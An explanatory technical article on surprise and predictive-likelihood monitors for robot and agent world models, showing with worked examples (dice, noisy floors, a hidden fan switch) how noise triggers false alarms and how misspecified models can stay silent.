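# Surprise and likelihood monitors that mistake random noise for model failure

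## What is a surprise monitor, and what is it meant to detect?

A surprise monitor is a component of an automated agent that compares the agent's predictions with what it then observes, and raises an alarm when the two disagree strongly. The agent plans with a world model, which assigns probabilities to what it will observe next, given its history and its action. For example, a delivery robot's world model might give 97% to the corridor staying clear if the robot rolls forward, 2% to a person stepping out of a doorway, and 1% to everything else. The robot picks its route by comparing what the model predicts for each option, so an error in the model becomes an error in the plan. More planning with the same model will not reveal the error, but comparing predictions with outcomes might.

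Robots already use monitors of this kind. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes "runtime verifiers" that compare predicted and observed transitions while the robot moves, quickly enough for the robot to act on the result.

### The cautious agent and its guarantee

An agent can also guard against errors in its model without any monitor, by planning for many models at once. The collection of world models that it treats as possible is its uncertainty set. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes the agent's problem as

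max over π of ( min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) )

where π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), P is a world model, 𝒫 is the uncertainty set, and R(π, P) is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. The agent picks the policy whose worst case is best. The set usually comes from data: the designer starts from the observed frequencies of each transition and admits every model whose probabilities lie within some margin of them. The precaution is worth having. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) proves, for a set of only two models, that a policy optimised for one of them can have a worst case roughly as bad as that of an arbitrary policy.

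*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines a more general agent of this type. The agent assigns a probability to each of countably many world models and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold, say 95%, and then maximises the worst case over those models. Sometimes it lets a mentor, who may be a human, choose the action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, while the probability of asking for help falls to zero.

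All of this depends on the true environment being among the models. Cohen and Hutter assume that it is. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) instead builds a set of models that contains the true environment with a confidence the user chooses (99.99% in the experiments). With at least that confidence, the policy's return is no lower than its computed worst case. But this confidence level only accounts for sampling error. It assumes that the designer has listed the states correctly and that the same action in the same state always has the same outcome probabilities. Raising it does not help if, for example, a wet floor changes how the wheels grip but the states don't include whether the floor is wet.

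A small example from Grand-Clément, used here for a different purpose, shows how the guarantee can fail. An agent repeatedly returns to a junction with two doors, one leading to a good room worth 1 point and the other to a bad room worth nothing. The uncertainty set contains two models, one in which the first door always leads to the good room and one in which the second always does. The best cautious policy tries a door at random, then always chooses whichever door the result showed to be good. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, this guarantees an expected return of 4.29 under either model. Now suppose a coin toss at every visit decides which room is behind the chosen door. Neither model describes that, and the agent earns 2.37 on average even though it made no mistake in its calculations.

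Cohen and Hutter point out that the set of all world models a computer could approximate is big enough to make their assumption innocuous, but nobody can carry out the computation with a set that large. Larger sets also make agents more timid, since each added model is another way things could go badly. A practical agent therefore works with a smaller set that may well exclude the truth, and it needs some sign when this has happened.

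Model failure is easy to detect in the two-door example. After the first try, the agent is certain which door is good, so it gives zero probability to finding a bad room behind that door. The first bad room there shows that the model is wrong. Real models usually give some probability to nearly every event, so someone has to decide how improbable an event must be to count as a sign of failure.

The alarm must also trigger a response. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025), it prompts the robot to re-examine its plan and look for a safe fallback; in other systems, a human takes over. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that detection alone doesn't prevent harm, and that stopping safely doesn't by itself recover the robot's task. Cohen and Hutter's agent already asks for help, but it decides when to ask by comparing values that its own models predict,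 which doesn't test whether those models are any good.

### Noise, ignorance and misspecification

Three dice separate the situations that a monitor may face.

The first die is fair, and the agent knows it. The agent still cannot predict the next roll, and a thousand further rolls would not improve its predictions. This is aleatoric uncertainty, or noise: unpredictability that would remain however much the agent learned. (*Alea* is Latin for a game of dice.)

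Nobody has examined the second die, so the agent allows that it may be fair or loaded. Part of the die's unpredictability is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's ignorance and would disappear after enough rolls.

In the third die example, a croupier switches between a fair die and a loaded one, following a rule that depends on the previous rolls. Every model the agent considers describes a single die with fixed chances. With more rolls, the agent will settle on the single die that fits best on average, but it will never learn the rule. This is misspecification, which means that no model the agent considers describes the true environment. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats this as a third kind of uncertainty, called "ontological", about whether the variables and the model class are adequate.

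These cases are harder to separate than the dice suggest. A coin toss normally counts as noise, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so the apparent noise would turn out to be ignorance. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) therefore defines aleatoric uncertainty only relative to a chosen modelling framework. Researchers also disagree about how to classify the third die, where the model class is wrong. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, one school counts the resulting error as aleatoric because no amount of data removes it within that class, while another does not, because a better class would remove it. The second convention is safer for a monitor, since a monitor is meant to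 detect a wrong model class.

### The scores

The simplest score is Shannon surprise, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the agent observed:

S = −ln P(o | h, a)

where o is the observation, h the history and a the action. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An event with probability 1 scores 0, one with probability 1/2 scores 0.69, and one with probability 1/1000 scores 6.91.

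Entropy is the average Shannon surprise that a model expects if it is correct:

H(P) = −Σ P(o) ln P(o)

For a fair die it is ln 6, or 1.79 nats. For a loaded die that shows a six half the time and each other face a tenth of the time, it is 1.50. KL divergence is the average extra surprise from predicting with one distribution, q, when another, p, is true:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(o) ln [p(o)/q(o)]

If the agent mistakes a fair die for the loaded one, it expects an average surprise of 1.50 nats per roll but gets 2.03. Of this, 1.79 nats are the entropy of the fair die, which would remain even with a perfect model, and the other 0.24 are the KL divergence, the extra surprise caused by using the wrong model. A monitor that measures only the total surprise can't separate the two.

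Entropy also gives the standard way of separating noise from ignorance. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) sets out this method before criticising it. The entropy of the agent's overall prediction equals the average entropy of its candidate models (the aleatoric part) plus the mutual information between the next observation and which candidate is true (the epistemic part). For the unexamined die, with even odds between fair and loaded, the overall prediction has an entropy of 1.71 nats, of which only 0.06 is epistemic. Nearly all of the agent's uncertainty about the next roll is noise, even though it has no idea which die it holds. Young criticises the usual claim that more data will remove the epistemic part. If the agent only sees rolls of an unrelated die, it will never learn anything about this one, although it could learn a good deal from a few rolls of the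 right die.

Bayesian surprise measures how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs. If w(ν) is the probability that the agent gave to world model ν before the observation, and w′(ν) the probability it gives afterwards, then

B = KL(w‖w′) = Σ w(ν) ln [w(ν)/w′(ν)]

Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi proposed the measure as an account of human surprise. According to *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013), Itti and Baldi also gave it a unit, the "wow", for a twofold change in the probability of a model. Some papers, such as *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain*, put the two distributions in the opposite order, which changes the values somewhat.

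Shannon and Bayesian surprise can disagree about which of two events is the more surprising, and the unexamined die is enough to show it.

| Roll | Probability before the roll | Shannon surprise | Belief that the die is loaded, after the roll | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.144 |
| Two | 0.13 | 2.01 | 0.375 | 0.032 |

A two is less likely than a six, and its Shannon surprise is nearly twice as high. But a six changes beliefs about the die more, so its Bayesian surprise is over four times as high.

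A predictive-likelihood alarm turns Shannon surprise into a decision. It averages the surprise over a window of the last n steps and goes off when the average passes a threshold c:

alarm if (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ)/n > c

With n = 1, the monitor evaluates each observation separately. With a longer window, a few odd events can pass without triggering an alarm, but the monitor responds more slowly. The designer has to choose both n and c, because the formula doesn't determine them.

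A monitor raises a false alarm when it signals a problem although the model is adequate, and it misses when it stays silent although the model is wrong in a way that matters. A robot's error about the colour of the wallpaper, for example, usually doesn't matter. Both definitions depend on the state of the model, which the monitor cannot observe, and not on the size of the surprise. An agent that correctly models the loaded die, with n = 1 and c = 2, raises a false alarm on about half of all rolls, because each face other than the six scores 2.30. If c is raised to 2.5, it never raises an alarm again, even if the die changes. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) rightly calls for developers to report both monitor misses and unnecessary interventions, since a designer can always improve one figure by letting the other get worse.

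### Eighteen definitions of surprise

The disagreement in the table is one example of how definitions of surprise differ. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) collects ten measures of surprise from neuroscience and machine learning. Several of them split into variants once the agent allows for abrupt changes in its environment, giving 18 definitions in total. The paper sorts these into four groups by what they measure.

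- Prediction surprise measures how unlikely or how far from the forecast the observation was, and Shannon surprise belongs here, together with ordinary prediction error.
- Change-point detection surprise measures how much better the observation fits an agent that has thrown away what it learned and gone back to its starting beliefs.
- Confidence-corrected surprise counts the same violated expectation for more when the agent held its belief more firmly.
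- Information-gain surprise measures how much the observation changed the agent's beliefs or its later predictions, and Bayesian surprise belongs here.

Some of the differences are only notational. The "state prediction error", one minus the probability of what happened, always rises and falls with Shannon surprise, so an experiment that only ranks events couldn't tell the two apart. Other differences are real. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that Bayesian surprise is not a function of Shannon surprise, because two observations with the same probability can change beliefs by different amounts. Measures in the change-point group can even move in the opposite direction from Shannon surprise. Suppose an event becomes more likely under an agent's starting beliefs while its probability under the agent's current beliefs stays the same. If the agent allows for abrupt changes, Shannon surprise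 falls because the event is now more probable overall, while the change-point score rises because a reset would now explain the event better.

The taxonomy describes surprise in brains and behaviour, but it also applies to monitors. An engineer who reports that a robot's surprise was high has not said which quantity was high. Only the change-point group comes close to measuring what a monitor is supposed to detect, and even there the comparison is with the agent's own starting beliefs, which may be as wrong as its present ones.

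### What a high score leaves open

Suppose a robot's range sensor returns a distance to which its world model gave a probability of one in a thousand. The Shannon surprise is 6.91 nats, and there are at least three possible explanations. It may be chance, since a robot that takes ten readings a second should meet an event this rare about every 100 seconds, even if its model is perfect. The model may be wrong, because someone has moved a wall or because it never described the building properly. Or the sensor may be faulty. The robot should carry on after a chance event, but switch to a fallback or ask for help if its model is wrong. If the sensor is faulty, it should stop trusting the reading, and perhaps the fallback too if that relies on the same sensor. Weighing these explanations also requires knowing how probable the reading would be under each one, and how common moved walls and broken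 sensors are. Shannon surprise depends on neither, so it is 6.91 nats in all three cases.

People face the same problem, and *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* (Nassar, Bruckner and Frank, 2019) shows how much they rely on context to solve it. Participants moved a shield around a circle to block balls from a cannon they could not see. In one condition, the cannon occasionally switched to a new aim and stayed there, so a ball far from the shield usually meant that the old estimate was obsolete. In the other, the aim drifted slowly and an occasional ball flew off in a random direction, so a ball equally far away gave almost no information about the aim. Participants appropriately learned more from surprising balls in the first condition and less from them in the second. The P300, a brain response that peaks a few hundred milliseconds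 after an event, grew with surprise in both. A larger P300 was associated with more learning in the first condition and less in the second, so the signal alone did not determine how much participants should learn.

People do less well when they have to estimate the level of noise themselves. In the experiment behind *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, noise and real change varied independently from block to block. Participants rightly learned faster when the environment changed more often. When only the noise increased, they should have learned more slowly, but they learned faster because they mistook the noise for change.

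## Why do likelihood alarms go off when the model is right?

A predictive-likelihood alarm can go off when the model is correct because part of Shannon surprise comes from the randomness of the world, and that part is often larger than what a modelling error would add. When the agent mistook a fair die for a loaded one, its average surprise was the sum of the die's entropy and a much smaller KL divergence. Average surprise splits this way for any process and any model.

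### Entropy plus KL divergence

Let p be the true distribution of the next observation and q the distribution that the model predicts. Observations arrive with the frequencies in p, but the monitor scores them with q, so the average surprise is −Σ p(o) ln q(o). Subtracting and adding Σ p(o) ln p(o) gives

−Σ p(o) ln q(o) = −Σ p(o) ln p(o) + Σ p(o) ln [p(o)/q(o)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the model equals the truth, so it is the part of average surprise that signals failure. The entropy H(p) does not depend on the model q, so changing the model cannot change it. When average surprise rises by a nat, the model may have got worse or the world may have got noisier.

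Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, use this identity to explain why models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, give higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. This is puzzling because a model that has learned the distribution of one set of images should assign low likelihoods to other kinds. House numbers are simpler pictures and so presumably have much lower entropy, which can outweigh their KL divergence from the model. They point out that this could happen even with a perfect model of the CIFAR-10 photographs. They did not measure the two terms, since entropy is hard to estimate for images, and they accept that poor model fit may also contribute.

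*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) describes a more direct test, which perturbs the unfamiliar images to raise their entropy. Detection was poor for very small perturbations but became almost perfect once the perturbation size passed about 0.01. The perturbations probably increased the KL divergence too, so the experiment doesn't isolate entropy. Still, the images were unfamiliar from the start, and the detector only detected them reliably after the perturbations made them noisier.

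### A quiet floor and a noisy floor

Suppose a robot predicts how far it will drift sideways at each step, in centimetres. Its model is a Gaussian with a spread (standard deviation) of 1 on a quiet floor and 10 on a noisy one, say loose gravel. Both predictions are exactly right. If σ is the stated spread and z is the distance between reading and prediction, measured in stated spreads, the Shannon surprise is

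S = ½ ln(2π) + ln σ + z²/2 = 0.92 + ln σ + z²/2

with a probability density in place of a probability, because the reading is continuous. The threshold is 3.5 nats and the monitor scores each step separately.

On the quiet floor ln σ is zero, so the alarm goes off only when a reading is more than 2.27 spreads from the prediction. On the noisy floor ln σ is 2.30, so even a reading that matches the prediction exactly scores 3.22, and a deviation of 0.75 spreads is enough to set off the alarm. The last row of the table adds a model that is wrong, whose prediction on the quiet floor is off by one spread.

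| Floor and model | Entropy | KL divergence | Average surprise | Steps with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, correct | 1.42 | 0 | 1.42 | 2.3% |
| Noisy, correct | 3.72 | 0 | 3.72 | 46% |
| Quiet, off by one spread | 1.42 | 0.50 | 1.92 | 10% |

The correct model on gravel sets off the alarm over four times as often as the wrong model on the quiet floor. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because the designer would have to raise it to 5.80 nats to cut false alarms on gravel to 2.3% of steps, and the wrong model would then set off the alarm on only 1.7% of steps on the quiet floor.

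On the quiet floor, a false alarm rate of 2.3% per step means about 23 false alarms in 1,000 steps, or one about every four seconds for a robot that takes ten readings a second. If the model is off by one spread on one quiet step in a hundred and right on the rest, only about 4% of the alarms will come from steps where it is wrong. Raising the threshold to 6.33 nats would cut false alarms to one per 1,000 steps, but the monitor would then catch only 1.1% of the steps where the model is wrong.

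The same arithmetic applies whenever statisticians test many observations. Hyndman and Frazier (2026), in *Anomaly detection using surprisals*, looked for unusual years in 29,240 French death rates by age and sex. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, they expected about 292 false alarms. They kept a finding only if at least three age groups of the same sex stood out in the same year. The remaining years coincided with wars, cholera outbreaks and the Spanish flu. The rule worked because wars and epidemics affect many age groups at once, whereas false alarms are scattered.

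The alarm also depends on the units of measurement. If the engineer records the drift in millimetres, the spread on the quiet floor becomes 10 instead of 1, every score rises by 2.30 nats, and the correct model triggers the alarm on 46% of quiet steps, even though the robot and the floor haven't changed. In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023) encountered a version of this problem at the self-driving car company Waymo. They divided the road into small bins to turn densities into probabilities, and found that surprise grows without limit as the bins shrink.

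### Subtracting the entropy

The obvious repair is to subtract the surprise that the model expected. Entropy-centred surprise is the Shannon surprise minus the entropy the model predicted for that step, H(q). For a Gaussian this entropy is 0.92 + ln σ + ½, so

S − H(q) = (z² − 1)/2

The score no longer contains ln σ, so it doesn't depend on the choice of units. On both floors, it now averages zero when the model is right. With a threshold of 2.08, either floor has false alarms on 2.3% of steps, and the alarm goes off on 10% of steps when the model's predictions are off by one spread.

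On gravel, however, an error of one spread is 10 centimetres, and an error of 1 centimetre would raise the alarm rate only from 2.31% to 2.38%. No other way of scoring a single reading would do much better, because the KL divergence is only 0.005 nats. Centring removes the false alarms caused by noise, but small errors are still hard to detect because of it.

Engineers have used this score for decades under another name. A Kalman filter, the standard algorithm for tracking a moving object, predicts each measurement and the spread of its likely error. The squared error divided by the predicted variance is called the "normalized innovation squared", which is z² for a single measurement. For m measurements at once, it averages m if the filter is right, and the entropy-centred surprise is half its excess over m. According to Barak Or (2025), in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics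 in Gated Kalman Filters*, engineers usually compare each value with fixed bounds or the running mean with m. *Schur-Neural KF* (2026), which adds a learned correction to the filter, reports results very close to theory over 1,500 simulated trajectories, with an average of 1.945 where theory gives 2, and 99.1% of values within the nominal 99% bound.

The Waymo researchers instead subtract the surprise of the most likely outcome. Their score is zero when that outcome occurs, which fits an earlier finding that the most expected event does not surprise people. For the robot's Gaussian, the score equals z²/2 and differs from entropy-centred surprise only by a constant. *Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dartboard on which every spot is equally likely. Each throw has a high Shannon surprise although there is nothing left to learn about the board.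 The Waymo score and entropy-centred surprise are both zero for every throw.

The two corrections give different results if the board is slightly uneven. Suppose the bull's-eye has a probability of 1% and 9,900 other spots have 0.01% each. A throw that hits one of the other spots scores 4.6 nats on the Waymo measure, because that spot is a hundred times less likely than the bull's-eye, but only 0.05 nats after subtracting the entropy. Entropy is the better baseline for a monitor because 99% of throws hit those spots.

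Centring also helps when the designer sets the threshold from past data. Hyndman and Frazier warn that a threshold based on scores pooled across different conditions controls only the average false-alarm rate. If the robot spends equal time on both floors and the threshold on raw surprise is set for 1% false alarms overall, the rate will be about 1.9% on gravel and 0.14% on the quiet floor. With centred scores, it is 1% on each.

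This last result depends on the Gaussian shape, because centring in general equalises only the average score. Every roll of a known fair die has a centred surprise of zero. A known loaded die that shows a six half the time scores −0.80 for a six and +0.80 for anything else, so a threshold of 0.5 would trigger the alarm on half its rolls. The remedy is to also divide by the standard deviation that the forecast implies. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) describes a test of this kind, proposed by Spiegelhalter in 1986, which standardises the Brier score (the squared gap between a forecast probability and what happened).

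### Errors in the stated spread

Entropy-centred surprise subtracts the entropy of the model, H(q), when the entropy to remove is that of the world, H(p). On average it therefore equals

H(p) − H(q) + KL(p‖q)

and it only isolates the KL divergence if the model has the amount of noise right. Suppose the quiet floor's true spread is 2 but the model states 1. The alarm then goes off on 26% of steps, even though the predicted drift is right on average. If the true spread is 1 and the model states 2, a prediction that is off by one true spread triggers the alarm on about 0.02% of steps instead of 10%, which is one way for a wrong model to stay silent.

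Many systems estimate the spread while they run, and the monitor can distort the estimate. Trackers commonly discard any measurement whose score is too high, assuming it is an outlier. The measurements that survive have too small a spread even when the filter is perfect, as Or shows. If the robot on the quiet floor discards every reading that triggers its alarm, the average z² of the rest is 0.86 instead of 1. An engineer who then sets the stated spread from the surviving readings will make it 7% too small, and the robot will discard more good readings than before. To correct for this, Or divides by the average that the discarding rule produces.

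Other systems adjust their noise estimates in response to surprise. The filter in *Mobility-Aware Localization in mmWave Channel* (2025), which locates moving radio devices, rescales the noise level it assumes whenever the average score over a window drifts from its expected value. *Dreamcatcher* (2026) applies a similar idea to video. It divides a world model's prediction errors by a running estimate of their usual size and caps the result so that no single feature dominates. These adjustments suit changing conditions, but a growing error in the model can also inflate the noise estimate.

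### Heavy tails

Even when the model's spread is correct, a monitor can raise frequent false alarms if the noise has heavy tails, meaning that very large deviations are more common than in a Gaussian with the same spread. A standard example is Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled here to unit variance. A reading four spreads from the prediction has a centred surprise of 7.5 nats under the Gaussian model. Gaussian noise produces a deviation at least that large on 0.006% of steps, or once every 26 minutes at ten readings a second. The Student-t noise produces one on about 0.6% of steps, or every 16 seconds.

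Closer to the centre, the two distributions are hard to tell apart. With the threshold at 2.27 spreads, the alarm rate is 2.9% under Student-t noise and 2.3% under Gaussian noise. The average centred surprise is zero in both cases, because z² still averages 1. Under Student-t noise, the Gaussian model is wrong by a KL divergence of 0.19 nats, but it also overstates the entropy by 0.19 nats, so the two errors cancel.

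Whether an alarm at four spreads is false depends on what the robot is deciding. The model is certainly wrong about how often such readings occur, but it may still be adequate for the decision. Suppose the robot brushes against a soft kerb when it drifts more than two spreads. Under the Gaussian model, the chance of this is 4.6% per step, and the true figure is 4.1%. The robot loses nothing by using the model, so the alarm is false for that purpose.

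Now suppose the robot is about to cross a narrow ramp in one step, and a drift of more than four spreads to either side would send it over the edge. The penalty is 1,000 points for a fall and 1 point for a detour. Under the Gaussian model, the expected penalty for crossing is 0.06, so the robot crosses. The true expected penalty is about 6, so the same alarm, from the same reading, is correct and important in this case.

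Dinparastdjadid and colleagues make a similar distinction for traffic. A driver can ignore a surprising event that doesn't affect their own actions, such as a nearby car changing lanes to move further away. They leave open how to define relevance. It seems sensible for a robot's monitor to judge each alarm against the plans the robot is currently considering, but to record the irrelevant alarms too, because a tail that doesn't affect plans in the corridor may do so on the next ramp.

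If large readings are common, the designer can keep the simple model and learn from past data how often each score occurs. This works even if the model is wrong, as long as it ranks the extreme readings in the right order. Hyndman and Frazier tested this by drawing 1,000 readings from a Student-t distribution and scoring them with a Gaussian. The Gaussian's tail probabilities were far too small, but the observed proportion of extreme scores was close to the truth, and so was the estimate from a curve fitted to the highest tenth of the scores.

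But the simple proportion needs a lot of data. Hyndman and Frazier suggest collecting enough to have about ten readings beyond the threshold, which means 10,000 readings for a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. The method also flags the same share of the readings it is calibrated on, however bad the model is, so the designer has to set the threshold during a period when there are other reasons to trust the model. Hyndman and Frazier advise assuming tails that are too heavy when in doubt, because in their simulations this did little harm, while tails that were too light caused lasting errors.

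### Averaging over a window

Averaging raw surprise over a window makes a wrong model harder to detect, even though a wrong model adds to surprise at every step while chance raises it on some steps and lowers it on others. Over 100 steps, the correct model's average on the noisy floor settles near 3.72 nats, above the threshold of 3.5, so it triggers the alarm almost every time. The wrong model on the quiet floor averages 1.92 nats and almost never triggers it.

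Once surprise is centred, averaging makes model errors easier to distinguish from noise. The score of a correct Gaussian model has a standard deviation of 0.71 nats on a single step and 0.07 when averaged over 100 independent steps, while an error of one spread adds 0.5 to the average whatever the length of the window. If the designer keeps the false-alarm rate at 2.3% per window, the monitor detects that error 10% of the time with one step, about three quarters of the time with 25 steps, and over 99.9% of the time with 100. A thousand steps contain ten separate windows of 100, so the expected number of false alarms falls from 23 with single-step checks to 0.23. However, at ten readings a second, a 100-step window delays detection by up to ten seconds, which may be too long if the robot is heading for the stairs.

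Some systems require several alarms in a row instead. The fault detector in *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) labels a robot "suspect" after a set number of consecutive alarms and "fault" after a larger number. It declares no new faults while the filter's uncertainty is too large. On the quiet floor, chance produces three alarms in a row only about once in 80,000 attempts. But a model that is off by one spread produces them only about once in 1,000 attempts, so this rule suits large, lasting faults better than small errors.

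Heavy tails make the average less reliable, because a single reading can dominate it. One reading ten spreads from the prediction adds 49.5 nats to the sum, which raises the average over 100 steps by as much as an error of one spread on every step. Under the Student-t noise, about 4% of 100-step windows contain a reading that extreme. A model that used the correct Student-t distribution would give that reading a centred surprise of only 8.5 nats.

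Correlated noise also causes false alarms. The calculation for 100 steps assumes that the readings are independent, but a gust of wind or a slowly warming sensor pushes many successive readings in the same direction. If the model ignores a correlation of 0.9 between successive prediction errors, fading steadily over longer gaps, then averaging over 100 steps reduces noise only about as much as averaging over 11 independent steps. The false-alarm rate rises from 2.3% to about 20% per window. Rules that require repeated alarms also become less reliable, because the alarms cluster. In the French death rates, a score in the top tenth was followed by another the next year 25% of the time, rather than the 10% expected if scores were independent from year to year.

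A model that accounted for the correlation would avoid this by using the last error to forecast the next. That would reduce the spread of the errors from 1 to 0.44, and the remaining errors would be independent from step to step. In general, a correct model's centred surprise averages zero at every step given everything before it, so its scores are uncorrelated over time even if the observations are correlated. Correlated scores therefore show that the model has missed something it could have predicted. Strictly speaking, the robot's model is misspecified, since a world model is supposed to predict from the history. But if the robot's plans depend only on the typical size of the drift, the extra alarms are still false.

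Some correlation between readings never fades, as when a sensor has a fixed offset that differs from one run to the next. Suppose such an offset accounts for half the variance of the readings, and the model treats them all as independent. With the threshold for 100 steps, the alarm will stay on in about one run in five however long the robot averages, because the offset never averages out. Philip Dawid's *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis* gives an example with this structure in which the forecaster re-estimates the mean and spread from all the readings so far. The estimates never converge to the true mean and spread across runs, but the forecasts of the next reading become nearly as good as those of someone who knows the whole process. If a robot updated its predictions this way, they would absorb the offset and the alarm would stop.

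## How can a wrong model leave a likelihood alarm silent?

A wrong model can keep a predictive-likelihood alarm silent by counting its errors as noise. Designers usually let a model estimate the spread of its predictions from data, and anything the model fails to explain increases that estimate. The estimated spread then roughly matches the size of the model's errors, so those errors no longer count as surprising.

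### The hidden switch

Suppose a hidden switch reverses a fan beside the corridor at every step, so that the robot drifts exactly 3 centimetres to the right, then 3 to the left, then 3 to the right again. The robot's model has no memory. It predicts the same Gaussian at every step, with a mean and spread fitted to past readings, which gives a mean of 0 and a spread of 3. Every reading is therefore exactly one spread from the prediction, and the Shannon surprise at every step is

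S = 0.92 + ln 3 + ½ = 2.52 nats

The model's entropy is also 2.52 nats, so the entropy-centred surprise is zero at every step, even though a model that included the switch could predict every reading perfectly.

This is a miss because the error affects the robot's plans. If a vase stands 2 centimetres to the right of the robot's path, the model gives a 25% chance of hitting it, whichever step the robot passes it on. In fact the robot is certain to hit the vase on one step and certain to clear it on the next. It could pass safely by waiting at most one step, but the model predicts no benefit from waiting.

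The average is zero because of how the model was fitted. Let m be the average squared error of the mean prediction on past data, and v the variance (the square of the stated spread). The average surprise is 0.92 + ½ ln v + m/(2v), which fitting minimises by setting v = m. Then z² averages 1 and the centred surprise averages exactly zero, however bad the mean prediction is. Suppose each reading also contained measurement noise with a spread of 0.1. The KL divergence would then be 3.40 nats per step, nearly seven times that of a model that is off by one spread. But the fitted model's entropy would be too high by the same amount, so the two errors would cancel in the average centred surprise.

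So the average centred score cannot detect errors that were already in the fitting data. It can detect some later changes, but not all. Suppose the switch jams and the fan now pushes the robot 3 centimetres to the right at every step. Each reading is still one spread from the prediction, so the score stays at zero. After 100 steps the robot is 3 metres off course, while the model predicts a total drift of about 30 centimetres in either direction.

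### Other evidence in the record

The centred score depends only on the size of each error, so the signs and their order don't affect it. Under the model, the signs are independent, like tosses of a fair coin, so the chance that twenty readings alternate perfectly is about one in 524,000. The correlation between successive readings is −1, but the model implies zero.

The score also varies too little. If the model were right, the centred surprise would have a standard deviation of 0.71 nats, but here it doesn't vary at all. Only about 10% of readings should lie between 2.7 and 3.3 centimetres from zero, so the chance of ten such readings in a row would be one in 14 billion. An alarm that responds only to high surprise will not detect this, but the designer could add a second alarm for scores that vary too little.

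*Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026), which uses a neural network to correct gyroscope readings, makes checks of this kind. It points out that entropy measures only the uncertainty in a model's predictions, not whether that uncertainty is correct, so it also examines the standardised errors (z) and the share of readings that fall inside the predicted intervals. In the switch example, z has the right mean and variance, 0 and 1, so checking those two numbers would not reveal the error. Checking the intervals would, because half the readings should lie within 2 centimetres of zero and none do.

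Both clues weaken when there is also real noise. Suppose the fan's push is added to Gaussian noise with a spread of 3. The fitted spread is then 4.24, and the centred score still averages zero. Its standard deviation is 0.61 instead of 0.71, a difference that could easily arise by chance in 100 readings. The order of the readings is much better evidence than their scatter, because the correlation between successive readings is −0.5, which in 100 readings is about five standard errors from zero.

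### A model that nothing can surprise

A fair-coin model is the extreme case. It gives every sequence of n tosses the same probability, (1/2)ⁿ, so the surprise is always 0.693 nats per toss. A thousand heads in a row score 693 nats, the same as any other sequence of that length. The model's entropy is also 0.693 nats per toss, so the centred score (surprise minus entropy) is always zero. The model predicts no scatter in its score, so a check for unusually low scatter finds nothing either. Changing the threshold or the window doesn't help, because the score doesn't depend on how the coin lands.

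If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, its entropy is 0.325 nats and the KL divergence is 0.368, which again add up to 0.693. Making the coin more biased increases the KL divergence and reduces the entropy by the same amount. Counting the heads would expose the bias quickly, but that tests the model against the possibility of a biased coin, which the surprise score does not do.

A wrong model can even predict the correct overall frequency of outcomes. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, describe a predictor that gives heads a 50% chance, either because the coin is fair or because it can't tell apart two coins with opposite biases. Suppose the two coins land heads 90% and 10% of the time and turn up equally often. Half of all tosses are heads, as predicted, and the average surprise is 0.693 nats, the same as for a fair coin. Someone who could tell the coins apart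 would average 0.325 nats.

### Neural networks that learn their errors as noise

The robot's model in the switch example had one spread for every step. Neural networks often predict a separate mean and variance for each input, and engineers usually train them by minimising the average Shannon surprise. For a Gaussian, leaving out the constant, the loss on one example is

½ ln v + e²/(2v)

where v is the predicted variance and e the error of the predicted mean. Training can reduce the loss by making e smaller or by moving v towards e². *Deep Learning-Based Metamodeling of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes how large errors are "explained away" by higher uncertainty. That study assumes noise-free data, so it attributes the "noise" its networks learn mainly to the limitations of the model.

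A high variance also slows the correction of the mean. Each training step moves the predicted mean in proportion to e/v, the error divided by the predicted variance. Once v has grown to match e², this is 1/e, so larger errors get weaker corrections. If the error is 3 in one region and 0.1 in another, the region with the smaller error is corrected 30 times as strongly, whereas training on squared error alone would favor the region with the larger error by the same factor. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) derives the same effect and calls it "optimization laziness".

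In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained a network on a sine curve of height 0.4 with noise of only 0.01. After ten million updates, it still fitted part of the curve badly and predicted a wide spread there. A network trained on squared error found the best fit in 100,000 updates. The true curve would have given the lowest loss in both cases, so the training process caused the poor fit. The first network began with roughly the best straight line, where errors above and below balance, and then improved only in some places. Those places came to dominate the training, and by the end the badly fitted points had about a hundredth of the influence they would have had under equal weighting.

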